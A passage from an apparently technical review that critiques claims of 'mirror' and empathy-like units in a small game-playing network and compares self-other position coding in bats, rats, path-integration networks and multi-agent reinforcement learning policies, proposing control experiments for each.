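Another problem with Wyrick's comparison is that the networks with a high index and those with a low index also differ in skill and depth, either of which could explain the difference in the index. His five examples with a high index have validation losses between 0.054 and 0.059, while his five with a low index have losses between 0.077 and 0.081, so the second group had not learned the game as well. Four of the five networks in the second group had three hidden layers, compared with none in the first. Wyrick does report that some networks with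 a fairly low loss also had a low index, so skill does not fully explain the difference.

### The early peak

The index peaked soon after the network reached basic competence, at a validation loss of roughly 0.06, then fell steadily as the network kept improving. Wyrick suggests that shared representations are richest at that early stage, when the network needs the most flexibility.

Image classifiers show a similar early peak in selectivity. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 network to classify photographs and measured how strongly each unit preferred one class. This preference rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next three to five epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Their measure divides the difference between a unit's responses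 by their sum, so a change in the scale of activations cannot explain the peak, though it could explain the peak in Wyrick's index, which has no such correction.

Ranadive and colleagues suspect that the early preferences are crude shortcuts that the network can use while it is still almost a linear function of its input. One such shortcut would be a sum of the players' symbols. The sum indicates that somebody is in distress, but Frog's distress and Toad's often require different moves, so further training favors separating them. On this account, the index declines because the network gets better at telling the characters apart.

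The image study also tested whether the early peak was useful. Penalising class preferences from the start of training made the final network significantly less accurate, while penalising them from the fifth epoch on made little difference. A similar experiment on Frog and Toad could penalise high Mirror Neuron Scores at different stages of training and test whether the network still learned when to help.

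### The pathways to "leap" and "help"

Wyrick also traced how distress signals might influence the choice of move. He followed the positive weights from the candidates and from units 9 and 11 to the second layer, and from there to the outputs. He describes three pathways, each through one second-layer unit:

| Second-layer unit | Inputs with positive weights | Move | Neither | Only Frog | Only Toad | Both |
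|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ("self-preservation") | 3, 7, 12, 13 and, weakly, 11 | Leap | 0.0007 | 0.0039 | 0.0027 | 0.0102 |
| 7 ("tactical help") | 9, 11 | Help | 0.0089 | 0.0046 | 0.0105 | 0.0026 |
| 1 ("empathy-influenced help") | 3, 9, 11, 12, 13 | Help | 0.0028 | 0.0033 | 0.0096 | 0.0052 |

Wyrick's interpretation of the first pathway is that the network confuses its partner's distress with its own and leaps over rough ground to protect itself. But a leap uses one unit of energy, and a stuck Frog has none. The pathway makes sense as self-preservation only if the 9 also marks characters who are losing energy but can still move. "Leap" is also the move the network gets wrong most often.

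The pathway's average effect seems small. The network converts its four output scores into probabilities with softmax, so the odds between two moves depend on the difference between their scores. Second-layer unit 0 has a weight of 9.6 to "leap" and an average weight of −3.8 to the other moves. Its activation rises by 0.0032 when only Frog is in distress, which raises the score for "leap" relative to the average of the others by 0.0032 × 13.4, or 0.043. This increases the odds of leaping by about 4%. The increase is about 3% when only Toad is in distress and 14% when both are. The calculation assumes that the published weights and activations are on the same scale, and the effect in individual states may be much larger than the average.

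Wyrick sees the third pathway as a functional counterpart of affective empathy, in which the network treats Toad's distress partly as its own. The mirror candidates contribute to this pathway, but when only Toad is in distress, about three quarters of the additional input through these positive weights comes from units 9 and 11, which hardly respond to Frog's distress or respond to it negatively, so the pathway might work almost as well without the candidates.

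One cannot determine this from the weights alone, especially from only the positive ones. The 12 units that Wyrick does not link to second-layer unit 0 have negative weights to it, and as a group they are less active when both characters are in distress. Part of unit 0's rise in activation in that scenario therefore comes from less negative input rather than a stronger mirror signal.

An ablation would test the pathways directly. An experimenter could silence units 3, 7, 12 and 13 and count how often the network still leaps and helps in each scenario. The layer has only 2,380 possible sets of four units, so the experimenter could silence each set in turn and see whether silencing the candidates has an unusual effect.

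Silencing the candidate units could do less damage than silencing random ones. Ranadive and colleagues found this in a fully trained ResNet-50 when they silenced the units with the strongest class preferences, although the opposite was true in the last group of layers. A small effect would not prove that the candidates are useless, because other units may carry the same signal.

### Controls for the input and for training

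The most direct way to test the effect of the shared symbol is to give each character its own symbol for distress. Each space could have a separate input for every symbol, set to 1 if the symbol is present and 0 otherwise, so that Frog's distress and Toad's reach a unit through different weights. Changing Toad's 9 to a 10 would not be enough, because a unit that responds to high numbers would still respond to both. If training gave both symbols large positive weights into the same units, the sharing would be learned.

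An experiment on a combat game based on StarCraft shows how much a control of this kind can change the conclusion. In *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026), five allied soldiers of three types shared one network, whose input included each soldier's type. A probe identified a soldier's type from the network's activations with about 74% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. When networks trained without the type information, accuracy fell to 49%, whether the soldiers earned rewards individually or as a team. Most of the apparent role structure therefore came from the input, not from the network learning to give its soldiers different roles. The remaining accuracy above chance may come from indirect clues, such as a soldier's speed.

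A language model can likewise respond to emotional words instead of to an emotional situation. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) separates the two by training probes either on texts with emotional keywords or on clinical vignettes that convey emotion without them, then testing each probe on the other set. In all six models, the probes trained on the vignettes transferred better. The equivalent test for Frog and Toad would train a probe to detect distress from the symbol 9, then test it on the energy numbers alone.

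Swapping the 4s and 5s that label the characters in the test states, and leaving everything else alone, would help explain units 9 and 11. If the units then responded to Frog's distress instead of Toad's, they would depend on the labels. If their responses did not change, they would have to depend on another cue, such as the energy numbers or where each character usually stands. A fuller test would train the network to choose moves for both characters, so that each could be "self" in some states and "other" in the rest.

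An untrained network is another important comparison, because some of the pattern should be there from the start. Take a unit with random weights, and let w̄ be its average weight on the 32 spaces for players. Suppose that each character is equally likely to be in any space, independently of the other, and hops when it is not in distress. Frog's distress raises its symbol from 4 to 9 and Toad's from 5 to 9. Before the ReLU, the average changes in the unit's sum are therefore:

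change for Frog = 5w̄

change for Toad = 4w̄

If nothing else in the input changes, both are positive whenever w̄ is positive. Random weights are usually as likely to be positive as negative, so this holds for about half of all units. The ReLU does not reduce this share and can increase it, because larger symbols make the sum vary more and the ReLU cuts off only the low values. At least half of the units in an untrained network should therefore have a positive Mirror Neuron Score, but only 5 of 17 do in the first layer of Wyrick's trained network. So the number of mirror-like units is not evidence that training produced them, although the size of their responses might be.

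Other fields have run into the same problem. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) re-examined a claim that image networks develop units tuned to particular numbers of objects. Such units also appeared in networks with random weights when the statistical test used too few images, and their response curves resembled those of neurons in monkeys. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the statistics used in interpretability research, similarly shows that a simple probe could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of a language model with random weights.

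The paper therefore recommends analysing a randomised copy of the network the same way as the trained one. In its own test on probes, this comparison removed some false findings and made others look much weaker. Summary scores need the same check, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that common ones are often too coarse to separate learned features from artefacts of the data or the architecture. It would be easy to check Wyrick's index by computing it for several hundred untrained networks of each size and comparing the trained networks with that distribution.

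### What "self" means, and the three proposed conditions

Wyrick anticipates the objection that a network of this kind has no self, and agrees that it has no agency, identity or awareness of other individuals. By "self" and "other" he means functional distinctions the network must make to predict the best move. The network has to treat Frog's energy differently from Toad's, because Frog's lack of energy limits what Frog can do, while Toad's may be a reason to help. In Wyrick's view, these distinctions emerge during training rather than being built in.

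This is a reasonable definition, and units 9 and 11 fit it. But part of the distinction between self and other is built into the data, because Frog has its own hopping symbol and every training label is a move for Frog. "Self" in this network means the character whose move the labels specify, so a shared response to Frog and Toad is a shared response to two characters in a scene. Calling it empathy adds a claim that measuring the activations does not test.

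Wyrick proposes that mirror patterns depend on three conditions:

- Capacity: the network should be large enough for the complexity of its input, but not so large that it can memorise the answers.
- Dependency: an agent's success should depend on what happens to the other agent.
- Uncertainty about identity: the network should sometimes be unable to tell which agent is which. Wyrick calls this the veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society.

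He combines them in a formula for the probability P that mirror patterns emerge:

P ∝ f(S/M, E) · g(D, I)

S is the complexity of the input, M the capacity of the network and E its error. D is the degree of dependency and I the uncertainty about identity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Wyrick leaves the exact form of the functions f and g to future research, so the formula makes no numerical predictions. But because it multiplies f by g, it implies that a good match between capacity and input cannot produce mirror patterns if g is zero.

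The 50 configurations varied only network size and training settings. All of them kept the common distress symbol and the rules that make the players depend on each other. Changing these would test the other two conditions. To reduce dependency, one could let the world scroll whenever Frog moves, so that a stuck Toad no longer holds Frog up. To vary uncertainty, one could give each character its own distress symbol and replace it with a common one in 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of states. The common symbol would itself account for part of any increase in the index, so the networks would need to be tested on states with separate symbols.

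In the conclusion, Wyrick mentions but does not describe follow-up experiments that reproduced mirror-like patterns in transformers. He hopes the approach will scale to large language models. Transformers would suit the missing control because they usually turn each symbol into its own list of learned numbers, so a 9 is not automatically similar to an 8 or a 10. If each character had a separate symbol for distress, the two symbols would start out unrelated, and researchers could track whether training brought their representations together.

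## Two networks that track two positions, with and without identity labels

Wyrick's game used the same distress symbol for each agent, so some of the sharing was built into the input. Position allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers have trained networks to track two agents whose movements arrive in separate parts of the input. In one such network, units respond to both agents' positions in nearly the same way, while in another, many units track only one agent. Both projects build on the discovery that some cells in animals fire according to another animal's position.

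### Social place cells

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, that fires when the animal is at a particular spot. In *Social place-cells in the bat hippocampus*, Omer, Maimon and colleagues (2018) looked for neurons that fire when another animal is at a particular spot. One bat hung still and watched another fly to one of two landing balls and back. The watching bat then had to fly to the same ball to get a reward. For each of 378 neurons in the watching bats, the researchers made two maps of its firing, one by the bat's own position in flight and one by the other bat's position.

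Of the 378 neurons, they classed 261 as place cells and 68 as social place cells, with 39 in both groups. If the two properties were independent, about 47 neurons (261 × 68 / 378) would be expected to have both. Neurons that map the bat's own position are therefore not especially likely to map another bat's. Among the 39, the correlation between the two maps ranged from negative to positive, so only some of them encoded position similarly for both animals.

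The watching bat was about to make the same flight, so its neurons might have reflected its own plans. To test this, Omer and colleagues looked at trials in which the bat later flew to the wrong ball and had presumably planned a different route. The social maps were similar to those from correct trials. Some neurons also responded to the position of a moving object, so not every social place cell is specific to other animals.

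Danjo, Toyoizumi and Fujisawa, in *Spatial representations of self and other in the hippocampus* (2018), found related cells in rats that had to watch another rat's path through a maze to find a reward. Some cells had identical fields for the two animals. A summary by the Japanese institute RIKEN (2018) lists four kinds of spatial model: one for the animal's own location, one for the other's, one for the two locations relative to each other, and one for "common" locations, which is active when either animal is there. The first two are agent-specific representations, and the last is shared.

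Later results vary with the species and the task. In *Multiplexed representation of others in the hippocampal CA1 subfield of female mice* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that most cells represented another mouse's position relative to the mouse being recorded. Ray and colleagues (2025) found neurons in a colony of wild bats that also represented other bats' identity, sex and rank. In *Hippocampal representation during collective spatial behaviour in bats* (2023), Forli and Yartsev note that reports of social responses vary much more than reports of ordinary spatial tuning, possibly because the tasks differ. Researchers working with an artificial network can change only the task.

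### A network with one target for both agents

Redman, Acosta and colleagues, in *Not so griddy* (2024), trained recurrent networks on path integration, which means updating an estimate of position from the direction and speed of movement. An agent at position z(t) that moves in direction θ(t) at speed v(t) will next be at

z(t+1) = z(t) + v(t)Δt · [cos θ(t), sin θ(t)]

The network receives the direction and speed of both agents at each step, as four numbers u = [θ₁, v₁, θ₂, v₂]. Its 4,096 recurrent units and 512 output units follow the equations

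r(t+1) = ReLU(W r(t) + V u(t))

p̂(t+1) = U r(t+1)

where r is the activity of the recurrent units, p̂ is the output, and W, V and U are learned weights. The output units imitate place cells. Each has a preferred spot, and its target activation for one agent depends on the agent's distance d from that spot:

D(d) = exp(−d²/2σ₁²) − ¼ exp(−d²/2σ₂²)

This is a narrow bump minus a wider, lower one, with widths σ₁ = 0.12 and σ₂ = 0.24. The factor of ¼ makes the target average out to zero across space, as the researchers intended, although their printed formula omits it. With two agents at distances d₁ and d₂, the target is the sum

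p = D(d₁) + D(d₂)

Swapping the agents leaves this sum unchanged. Redman and colleagues chose the sum partly because many hippocampal neurons respond to both the animal itself and others. They therefore built mixed selectivity into the output layer, and the open question is what the recurrent layer learns.

The researchers estimated the two positions by taking the preferred spots of the six most active output units and dividing them into two groups with k-means clustering. This method repeatedly assigns each spot to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its assigned spots. The final centres are the estimated positions. They don't indicate which agent is which, so the researchers matched them to the agents in whichever order gave the smaller error.

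In an arena 2.2 metres wide, the error was below 10 centimetres on nearly half of 5,000 test paths. The networks could also track a single agent with an error below 10 centimetres. Networks trained on one agent were off by about a metre when tracking two.

### Maps drawn from either agent's position

Redman and colleagues mapped each recurrent unit's average activation when the first agent was in each part of the arena. Maps made using the second agent's position were nearly identical to these. The researchers did not find this surprising, because nothing in the loss (the error that training reduces) distinguishes the agents.

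But a symmetrical loss does not force the units to be shared. Half of the recurrent units could track agent 1 and the other half agent 2, and the output layer could add the two halves to match the summed target just as well. The symmetry only makes a unit as likely to specialise in one agent as in the other.

The way each path begins may matter more. The initial activity of the recurrent units is

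r(0) = B p(0)

where B is another set of learned weights and p(0) is the summed target for the two starting positions. The sum might show that one agent is at the west wall and one at the east wall, but not which of them is agent 1. The velocities have separate channels and the starting positions do not, so nothing directly links a velocity to a position.

Suppose agent 1 moves 10 centimetres north and agent 2 moves 10 centimetres south. The western agent should end up further north if it is agent 1 and further south if it is agent 2. The network receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. If it leaves both agents where they started, each estimate is off by 10 centimetres. The combined error is 14 centimetres, because the researchers treat the two positions as a single point with four coordinates. Such errors are close to the network's typical error of about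 10 centimetres, so its accuracy does not show that it can match velocities to positions.

Redman and colleagues do not discuss this ambiguity, but it weakens their explanation. If the two agents' starting positions follow the same distribution, a unit's two maps must be identical at the start of a path, whatever the network has learned. The maps can diverge only as the agents move, and each path lasts just 20 steps. The separate velocity channels are therefore a weak identity cue, and the network may have had little opportunity to learn agent-specific codes for position.

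The published comparison also covers only the units with the highest scores for certain spatial patterns, and it gives no correlation between the maps. The researchers selected these units from the first agent's maps, so they would probably have missed a unit that followed only the second agent. A unit that followed only the first would have shown up as a mismatch between the maps.

Identical maps also do not show how a unit combines the two positions. One unit might add a contribution from each agent at the west wall, while another might respond only when both are there. Either unit would have a bright west wall in both maps. To check how much the second agent affected the maps, Redman and colleagues redrew them with one agent moving and the other's velocity inputs set to zero. The maps changed little, so these units probably do not need both agents to respond.

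### Grid, border and relative-position tuning

Networks trained to path-integrate with one agent tend to develop units that resemble grid cells. Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, which is connected to the hippocampus, and they fire at many locations arranged in a triangular lattice. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of grid cells, networks trained on place-cell targets like these develop grid units whose lattices all share the same orientation.

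To measure how grid-like a unit is, researchers compare its map with shifted copies of itself. The result is a second map that brings out repeating patterns. They then rotate this second map and correlate it with the unrotated version:

grid score = ½(c₆₀ + c₁₂₀) − ⅓(c₃₀ + c₉₀ + c₁₅₀)

Here c₆₀ is the correlation after a 60° rotation, and so on. A triangular lattice matches itself after 60° and 120° but not after the other three rotations, so it gets a high score.

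Networks trained on two agents had lower grid scores than networks trained on one, but higher scores for border tuning (activity along a wall) and band tuning (activity in parallel stripes). To test whether this was because each agent had only half of the network, Redman and colleagues trained a network of half the size on a single agent. Its units did not resemble those of the two-agent network. This result also counts against the possibility that the two-agent network had split into two independent trackers, since each half should then have resembled the smaller network.

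The activity of the whole population also changed. In networks trained on one agent, it lay on a doughnut-shaped surface, as expected from a lattice that repeats in two directions. The researchers found no clear sign of this shape in the two-agent networks. We cannot tell from this whether the agents share a code, because two positions have four coordinates, so even two intact grid codes would together form a four-dimensional surface.

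The researchers also mapped activity against the position of one agent relative to the other, (x₁ − x₂, y₁ − y₂). Most units carried little information about relative position, but some carried a lot, and many of these were most active when the agents were close together. To find out which units mattered, the researchers silenced those with the highest scores of each kind. They compared the resulting error with the error after silencing equally many random units, and repeated this for 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the layer. The table gives the number of these five tests in which the targeted units caused significantly more damage:

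| Units silenced | Network trained on one agent | Network trained on two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Highest grid scores | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Highest border scores | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Highest band scores | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Most information about relative position | – | 5 of 5 |

With two agents, only the units tuned to relative position were consistently more important than randomly chosen ones. Redman and colleagues had expected this, because two agents are harder to track when they are close together.

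Plotting a unit's activity against the agents' relative position also tests whether the unit distinguishes them. Swapping the labels turns (x₁ − x₂, y₁ − y₂) into its negative, which rotates the map by 180°. If a unit treats the agents alike, its map should look the same after the rotation. A unit that responds only when agent 1 is west of agent 2 would fail the test. The published examples are consistent with a code without labels. Many maps peak at the centre, which the rotation leaves in place, and a border unit is active at both extremes of x₁ − x₂. The test could be applied to all 4,096 units.

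This relative tuning differs from what Zhang and colleagues found in mice. The mouse cells represent another animal's position relative to the mouse itself, but neither agent in Redman's network has the role of self.

### A network with separate targets for self and partner

*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents search a maze together and exchange short messages. One network in the system tracks the positions of an observer and a partner, using the observer's velocity and an estimate of the partner's velocity based on several camera frames. It receives each agent's starting position and heading separately, so unlike Redman's network, it has a direct cue to which movements belong to which starting position.

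The recurrent part is an LSTM, a network with gates that control what it stores and forgets. The supplement describes it in two ways. In one version, a single LSTM processes both agents with the same weights, and a learned label accompanies the observer's velocity, much as a policy shared by several agents can receive a label for the agent it controls. In the other version, each agent has its own LSTM. Both versions then add the two results:

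h = hₛ + hₚ

where hₛ is the activity for the observer (self) and hₚ the activity for the partner. The sum passes through a layer of 256 units called the bottleneck. From there, separate outputs predict the observer's position and heading, the partner's position and heading, and the distance between the two agents. The loss has a term for each:

loss = error for self + error for partner + error for distance

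A single LSTM needs the identity label. Without it, swapping the two agents' data would leave h unchanged, so the network could not assign each prediction to the correct output.

The separate targets also limit what kind of code can work. Assume that the layers between h and the position outputs are linear, as they are in the single-agent network that Fang and colleagues extended. The output for the observer's position is then based on

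S h = S hₛ + S hₚ

where S is a matrix of weights. For the output to be right wherever the partner is, S hₚ must stay the same when the partner moves. The output for the partner's position must likewise ignore the observer's movements. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the two positions into directions that can be read separately.

Both agents' positions can be recovered exactly even when no single unit specialises in one agent. Suppose the agents are at positions s and p along a line, and that one unit has the activation s + p and another s − p. Half the sum of the two activations is s, and half the difference is p.

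Nevertheless, Fang and colleagues found specialised units when they compared activity while only the observer moved, only the partner moved, both moved or neither moved. Some units were active when the observer moved through a particular area but hardly responded when only the partner moved. Others, which the researchers call social place cells, showed the reverse pattern. A third group responded to both agents, often most strongly when both were moving.

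These conditions cross which agents move but not the agents' positions. A fully crossed test would pair every observer position with every partner position, which could show whether a mixed unit adds the two positions or responds only to particular combinations.

### Mutual information as a sorting measure

To sort the units, Fang and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each unit's activation and each agent's position. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an activation A and the observer's position S, it is

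I(A; S) = Σ p(a, s) · log₂ [p(a, s) / (p(a) · p(s))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of activation a and position s, and p is the probability of each. If the activation and the position are independent, every logarithm is zero and so is the total.

For example, suppose that the observer and the partner are each in the west or the east, and that all four combinations are equally likely. Five invented units give these results:

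| Unit | Both east | Only self west | Only partner west | Both west | Information about self | Information about partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Partner unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Counting unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Difference unit | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Same-side unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

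The counting unit's activation is the number of agents in the west. Without it, the observer is equally likely to be on either side, which is one bit of uncertainty. An activation of 0 or 2, which occurs half the time, reveals which side the observer is on. An activation of 1 leaves both sides equally likely. On average, the unit therefore provides half a bit of information about the observer's position.

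In the network, units tuned to the observer carried a lot of information about its position and almost none about the partner's. Social place cells showed the opposite, and plotting information about the observer's position against information about the partner's separated both groups from the mixed units. Such a plot cannot show whether a mixed unit is shared, however, because the counting unit and the difference unit would occupy the same point. The counting unit is shared, since it becomes more active when either agent is in the west, whereas the difference unit becomes more active when the observer is there and less active when the partner is.

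The plot can also miss units that respond to the relation between the agents. The same-side unit provides a full bit of information about whether the agents are on the same side, but none about either agent's position alone. In the crossed design, it shows only an interaction between the two positions. Fang and colleagues looked for relational tuning separately and found units that preferred short, medium or long distances between the agents.

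Two further problems can distort the measure. If the agents tend to stay together, a unit that follows only the observer will also carry information about the partner's position. And with limited data, chance patterns push estimates of mutual information above zero. To deal with the second problem, Omer and colleagues shuffled their data to estimate how much spatial information would appear by chance, and counted a bat's neuron as tuned only if its spatial information exceeded 95% of the shuffled values.

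### What the lesions show

In the silencing test described earlier, the researchers silenced 20 units tuned to the distance between the agents and ran 50 episodes per condition. In another test, they silenced social place cells in the LSTM, and the network became worse at predicting positions and much less accurate at predicting the partner's path.

The control with random units shows that the distance units matter for estimating distance. It does not show that the network keeps the two agents' positions apart. For that, one would have to silence the self-tuned and the partner-tuned units in turn and measure the error for each agent:

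| Units silenced | Expected error for self | Expected error for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-tuned | Large increase | Little change |
| Partner-tuned | Little change | Large increase |
| Equally many random units | Similar moderate increase | Similar moderate increase |

Neuroscientists call the pattern in the first two rows a double dissociation. If silencing the partner-tuned units harmed both predictions equally, the units might contribute to tracking in general, even though their activity follows only the partner. Fang and colleagues report effects on position and distance, but they don't report this comparison of the two agents.

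The location of the silenced units also matters. If the observer and the partner have separate LSTMs, units in the partner's LSTM can respond only to the partner, because they receive no information about the observer. Silencing units in the bottleneck provides better evidence of learned specialisation, because the bottleneck comes after the two streams have been added together.

### Why the two networks are hard to compare

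The simplest explanation for the opposite results is that a common target leads to a shared code, while separate targets lead to separate ones. The argument about S h supports the second half of this explanation, at least for directions in the population. But the networks differ in many other ways:

| | Redman's network | Fang's network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | Added together without labels | Entered separately |
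| Velocities | Exact for both agents | An estimate from images for the partner |
| Recurrent part | 4,096 ReLU units | One or two LSTMs with 128 units each |
| Training before the two-agent task | None | Single-agent training for the self stream |
| Targets | One summed map | Separate maps for each agent, and their distance |
| Units examined | Recurrent layer | Mainly the bottleneck and the layer for distance |
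| Main evidence | Maps drawn from each agent's position | Mutual information and four movement conditions |

Several of these differences could separate the codes even if the targets were the same. The partner's velocity is less reliable than the observer's, so processing the two differently might be useful. The self stream also begins with weights from a network that already tracks one agent, and may keep some of that organisation. Both papers also illustrate their findings with selected units, and a few typical maps cannot show how common shared and agent-specific units are in either network.

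The comparison therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the training target influences whether the codes separate. Another identity cue, the labelled starting positions, also varies with the target, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The best approach would be to change one cue at a time in the same network. Redman and colleagues have published their code, so an experimenter could start from their model and keep its size, paths and training settings. They suggest that future work should include both separate and mixed place cells in the target.

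The first change would be to label the starting positions by giving each agent its own weights:

r(0) = B₁ p₁(0) + B₂ p₂(0)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the place-cell patterns for the two agents. If B₁ and B₂ are equal, this is the original model. If they differ, the network can link each starting position to the right velocity.

The second change would be to the target. The network would have two sets of 512 output units, trained on

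p₁ + c·p₂ and p₂ + c·p₁

where c is a number from 0 to 1. When c is 0, each set predicts one agent, as in Fang's network. When c is 1, both sets predict the same sum, as in Redman's. In between, the outputs still distinguish the agents, but the difference between them shrinks. The number of output units stays the same throughout, so it cannot explain any change in the code.

The most informative case is c = 1 with labelled starting positions. The network could then track the agents separately, but keeping their identities apart would not lower its loss. If the units still specialised, the input cues would be enough to separate the codes. If they specialised only at lower values of c, that would suggest that the target matters. Unlabelled starting positions with c = 0 would be a check, because the network should then often assign the positions to the wrong agents.

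For each unit, the experimenter should correlate the two agents' maps and calculate the mutual information between the unit's activity and each agent's position. The experimenter should also train linear probes to decode agent 1's position from the whole recurrent layer. If the network represents both positions but not which agent each belongs to, a decoder could recover the pair of positions but not reliably identify agent 1's.

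Finally, the experimenter should silence the units tuned to each agent and, for comparison, equally many random units, measuring the error for each agent separately. At c = 1, the outputs no longer indicate which agent is which, so the experimenter would have to match the estimated positions to the agents using their known paths. The experimenter should repeat all of this with several sets of random starting weights, because a symmetrical target allows a unit to specialise in agent 1 in one network and agent 2 in the next. Averaging across such networks could make the units look shared even though every network had separated the agents.

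## One policy shared by several agents and told which agent it is

Redman's and Fang's networks track two agents at once. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error to earn rewards, a single network often chooses each agent's action in turn, based on that agent's observation. This practice, called parameter sharing, trains the same weights on every agent's experience. A shared unit in such a network responds to an observation the same way whichever agent the network is acting for.

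If nothing identifies the agent, two agents with the same observation get the same action probabilities. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, work out the cost for a game in which two players each pick one of two actions. Both earn 1 if their actions differ and 0.5 if they match. If the shared network picks the first action with probability α, the expected reward is

0.5α² + 2α(1 − α) + 0.5(1 − α)² = 0.75 − (α − 0.5)²

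The best it can do is 0.75, by choosing at random, while two players who settle on different actions earn 1.

The usual remedy is to add a one-hot label to the observation. The label has one number per agent, 1 for the agent in question and 0 for the others. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) still uses this method, for simulated cars that are physically identical. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) notes that labels make training more stable but tie the network to a fixed number of agents, because each agent needs its own place in the input.

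### What the label does in the first layer

Let o be the observation and e the label. The first layer computes

h = ReLU(W o + L e + b)

where W and L are weights and b is a list of constants. Because e contains a single 1, L e is just the column of L that belongs to agent i. Calling this column uᵢ gives

h = ReLU(W o + b + uᵢ)

The agent's label adds an offset to each unit's sum that does not depend on the observation. The weights on the observation are the same for every agent.

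Changing the label from one agent to another therefore changes a first-layer unit's activation by at most the difference between the two offsets. The unit also cannot respond more strongly to one observation for agent A and to the other for agent B, because the offset shifts the sums for both observations equally and the ReLU never reverses their order. This layer could not produce the reversed preferences that Pomper and colleagues recorded in a monkey neuron.

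But the offset can decide whether a unit becomes active at all. Here are three invented units that all have a weight of 1 on the same input, which is 4 when food is nearby and 0 when it is not:

| Unit | Offset for A | Offset for B | A, no food | A, food | B, no food | B, food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

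The activations are the same as those of the distress unit, the offset distress unit and the Frog-distress unit in the crossed design. Unit 3 looks specific to A only because B's sum never rises above zero. An input of 6 would activate it for B as well.

Later layers can combine these signals. Suppose the score for approaching the food is twice the activation of unit 3 minus the activation of unit 1. When food is nearby, the score is 2 × 4 − 4 = 4 for A and 0 − 4 = −4 for B, so A approaches the food and B avoids it, even though their observations are the same. With enough units, a labelled network can approximate any division of labour.

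### Swapping the label

When a one-hot label tells the policy which agent it is, an experimenter can change the label while holding the observation fixed. Running every observation with every label gives a complete crossed design. In a network with separate inputs for self and partner, exchanging the agents also changes what the network receives about their positions.

A unit's variance then splits into parts for the observation, the label and their interaction. All of unit 1's variance comes from the observation. Unit 2's is 80% from the observation and 20% from the label, and unit 3's is split equally among the three parts. The interaction must be exactly zero before the first layer's ReLU, so measuring it there checks the analysis. To test whether the network uses a difference in a unit's activation between labels, the experimenter can patch the activation under B's label into a run with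 A's label and see whether the action changes.

A unit whose activation doesn't change when the agent label is swapped may still depend on identity if the observation contains other clues, such as the speed of a StarCraft soldier. Swapping can also pair a label with an observation that never occurred with it in training, so the experimenter should favour observations that several agents have encountered. If the network has a memory, the experimenter must swap the label from the start of the episode, or the memory may still carry the old label.

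In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained a small shared network, with and without agent labels, to steer agents across a grid to a common goal. With labels, the outcome ranged from stable coordination to complete failure, depending on the size of the grid and how crowded it was. Without labels, these distinct regimes disappeared, and success no longer depended on crowding. Because the labels affected the whole course of training, comparing units between the two networks would not isolate how the labelled one uses its labels.

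### Hidden activations in the pruning study

*Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sung, 2023) includes an early comparison of hidden activations. Six agents had to gather food. Each item's level was higher than any single agent's skill level, so collecting it took several agents standing next to it whose skill levels added up to at least the item's level. One version of the network used one-hot agent labels. In another, each agent had its own subnetwork, made before training by removing randomly chosen units from a common network. Agents still shared any units that their subnetworks had in common.

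Kim and Sung gave three agents the same observations and plotted their hidden activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar patterns close together in two dimensions. With labels, the three agents' activations overlapped heavily or hardly varied, while with subnetworks they overlapped only partly. They conclude that subnetworks can better represent differences between agents.

Some of this separation was built into the network. In its critic, which estimates future reward, each agent lost 90% of the 128 units in the last hidden layer. That left each agent about 13 units, and two agents would have only one or two in common on average, so their activations would differ even before training. In the part of the network that chooses actions, each agent lost at most 10% of any layer, so two agents would share about 81% of the units even in the most heavily pruned layers.

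The overlap in the labelled network is also hard to interpret, because t-SNE does not measure how large it is. If the offsets are small compared with the variation between observations, the agents' activations will overlap on the plot even if a linear probe could identify the agent perfectly. Splitting the variance as described above would show how much the label contributes.

### Interference between gradients

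Kim and Sung blame the poor specialisation of labelled networks on limited capacity. Tessera and colleagues put more weight on how the networks learn. They extended their game to n agents with n actions, played over ten steps, with every agent seeing everyone's previous actions. In the Specialisation Game, an agent earns 1/k if k agents, including itself, choose its action. In the Synchronisation Game, it earns 1/(n − k + 1), which is highest when everyone chooses the same action. The average rewards were:

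| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared, no labels | Shared, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

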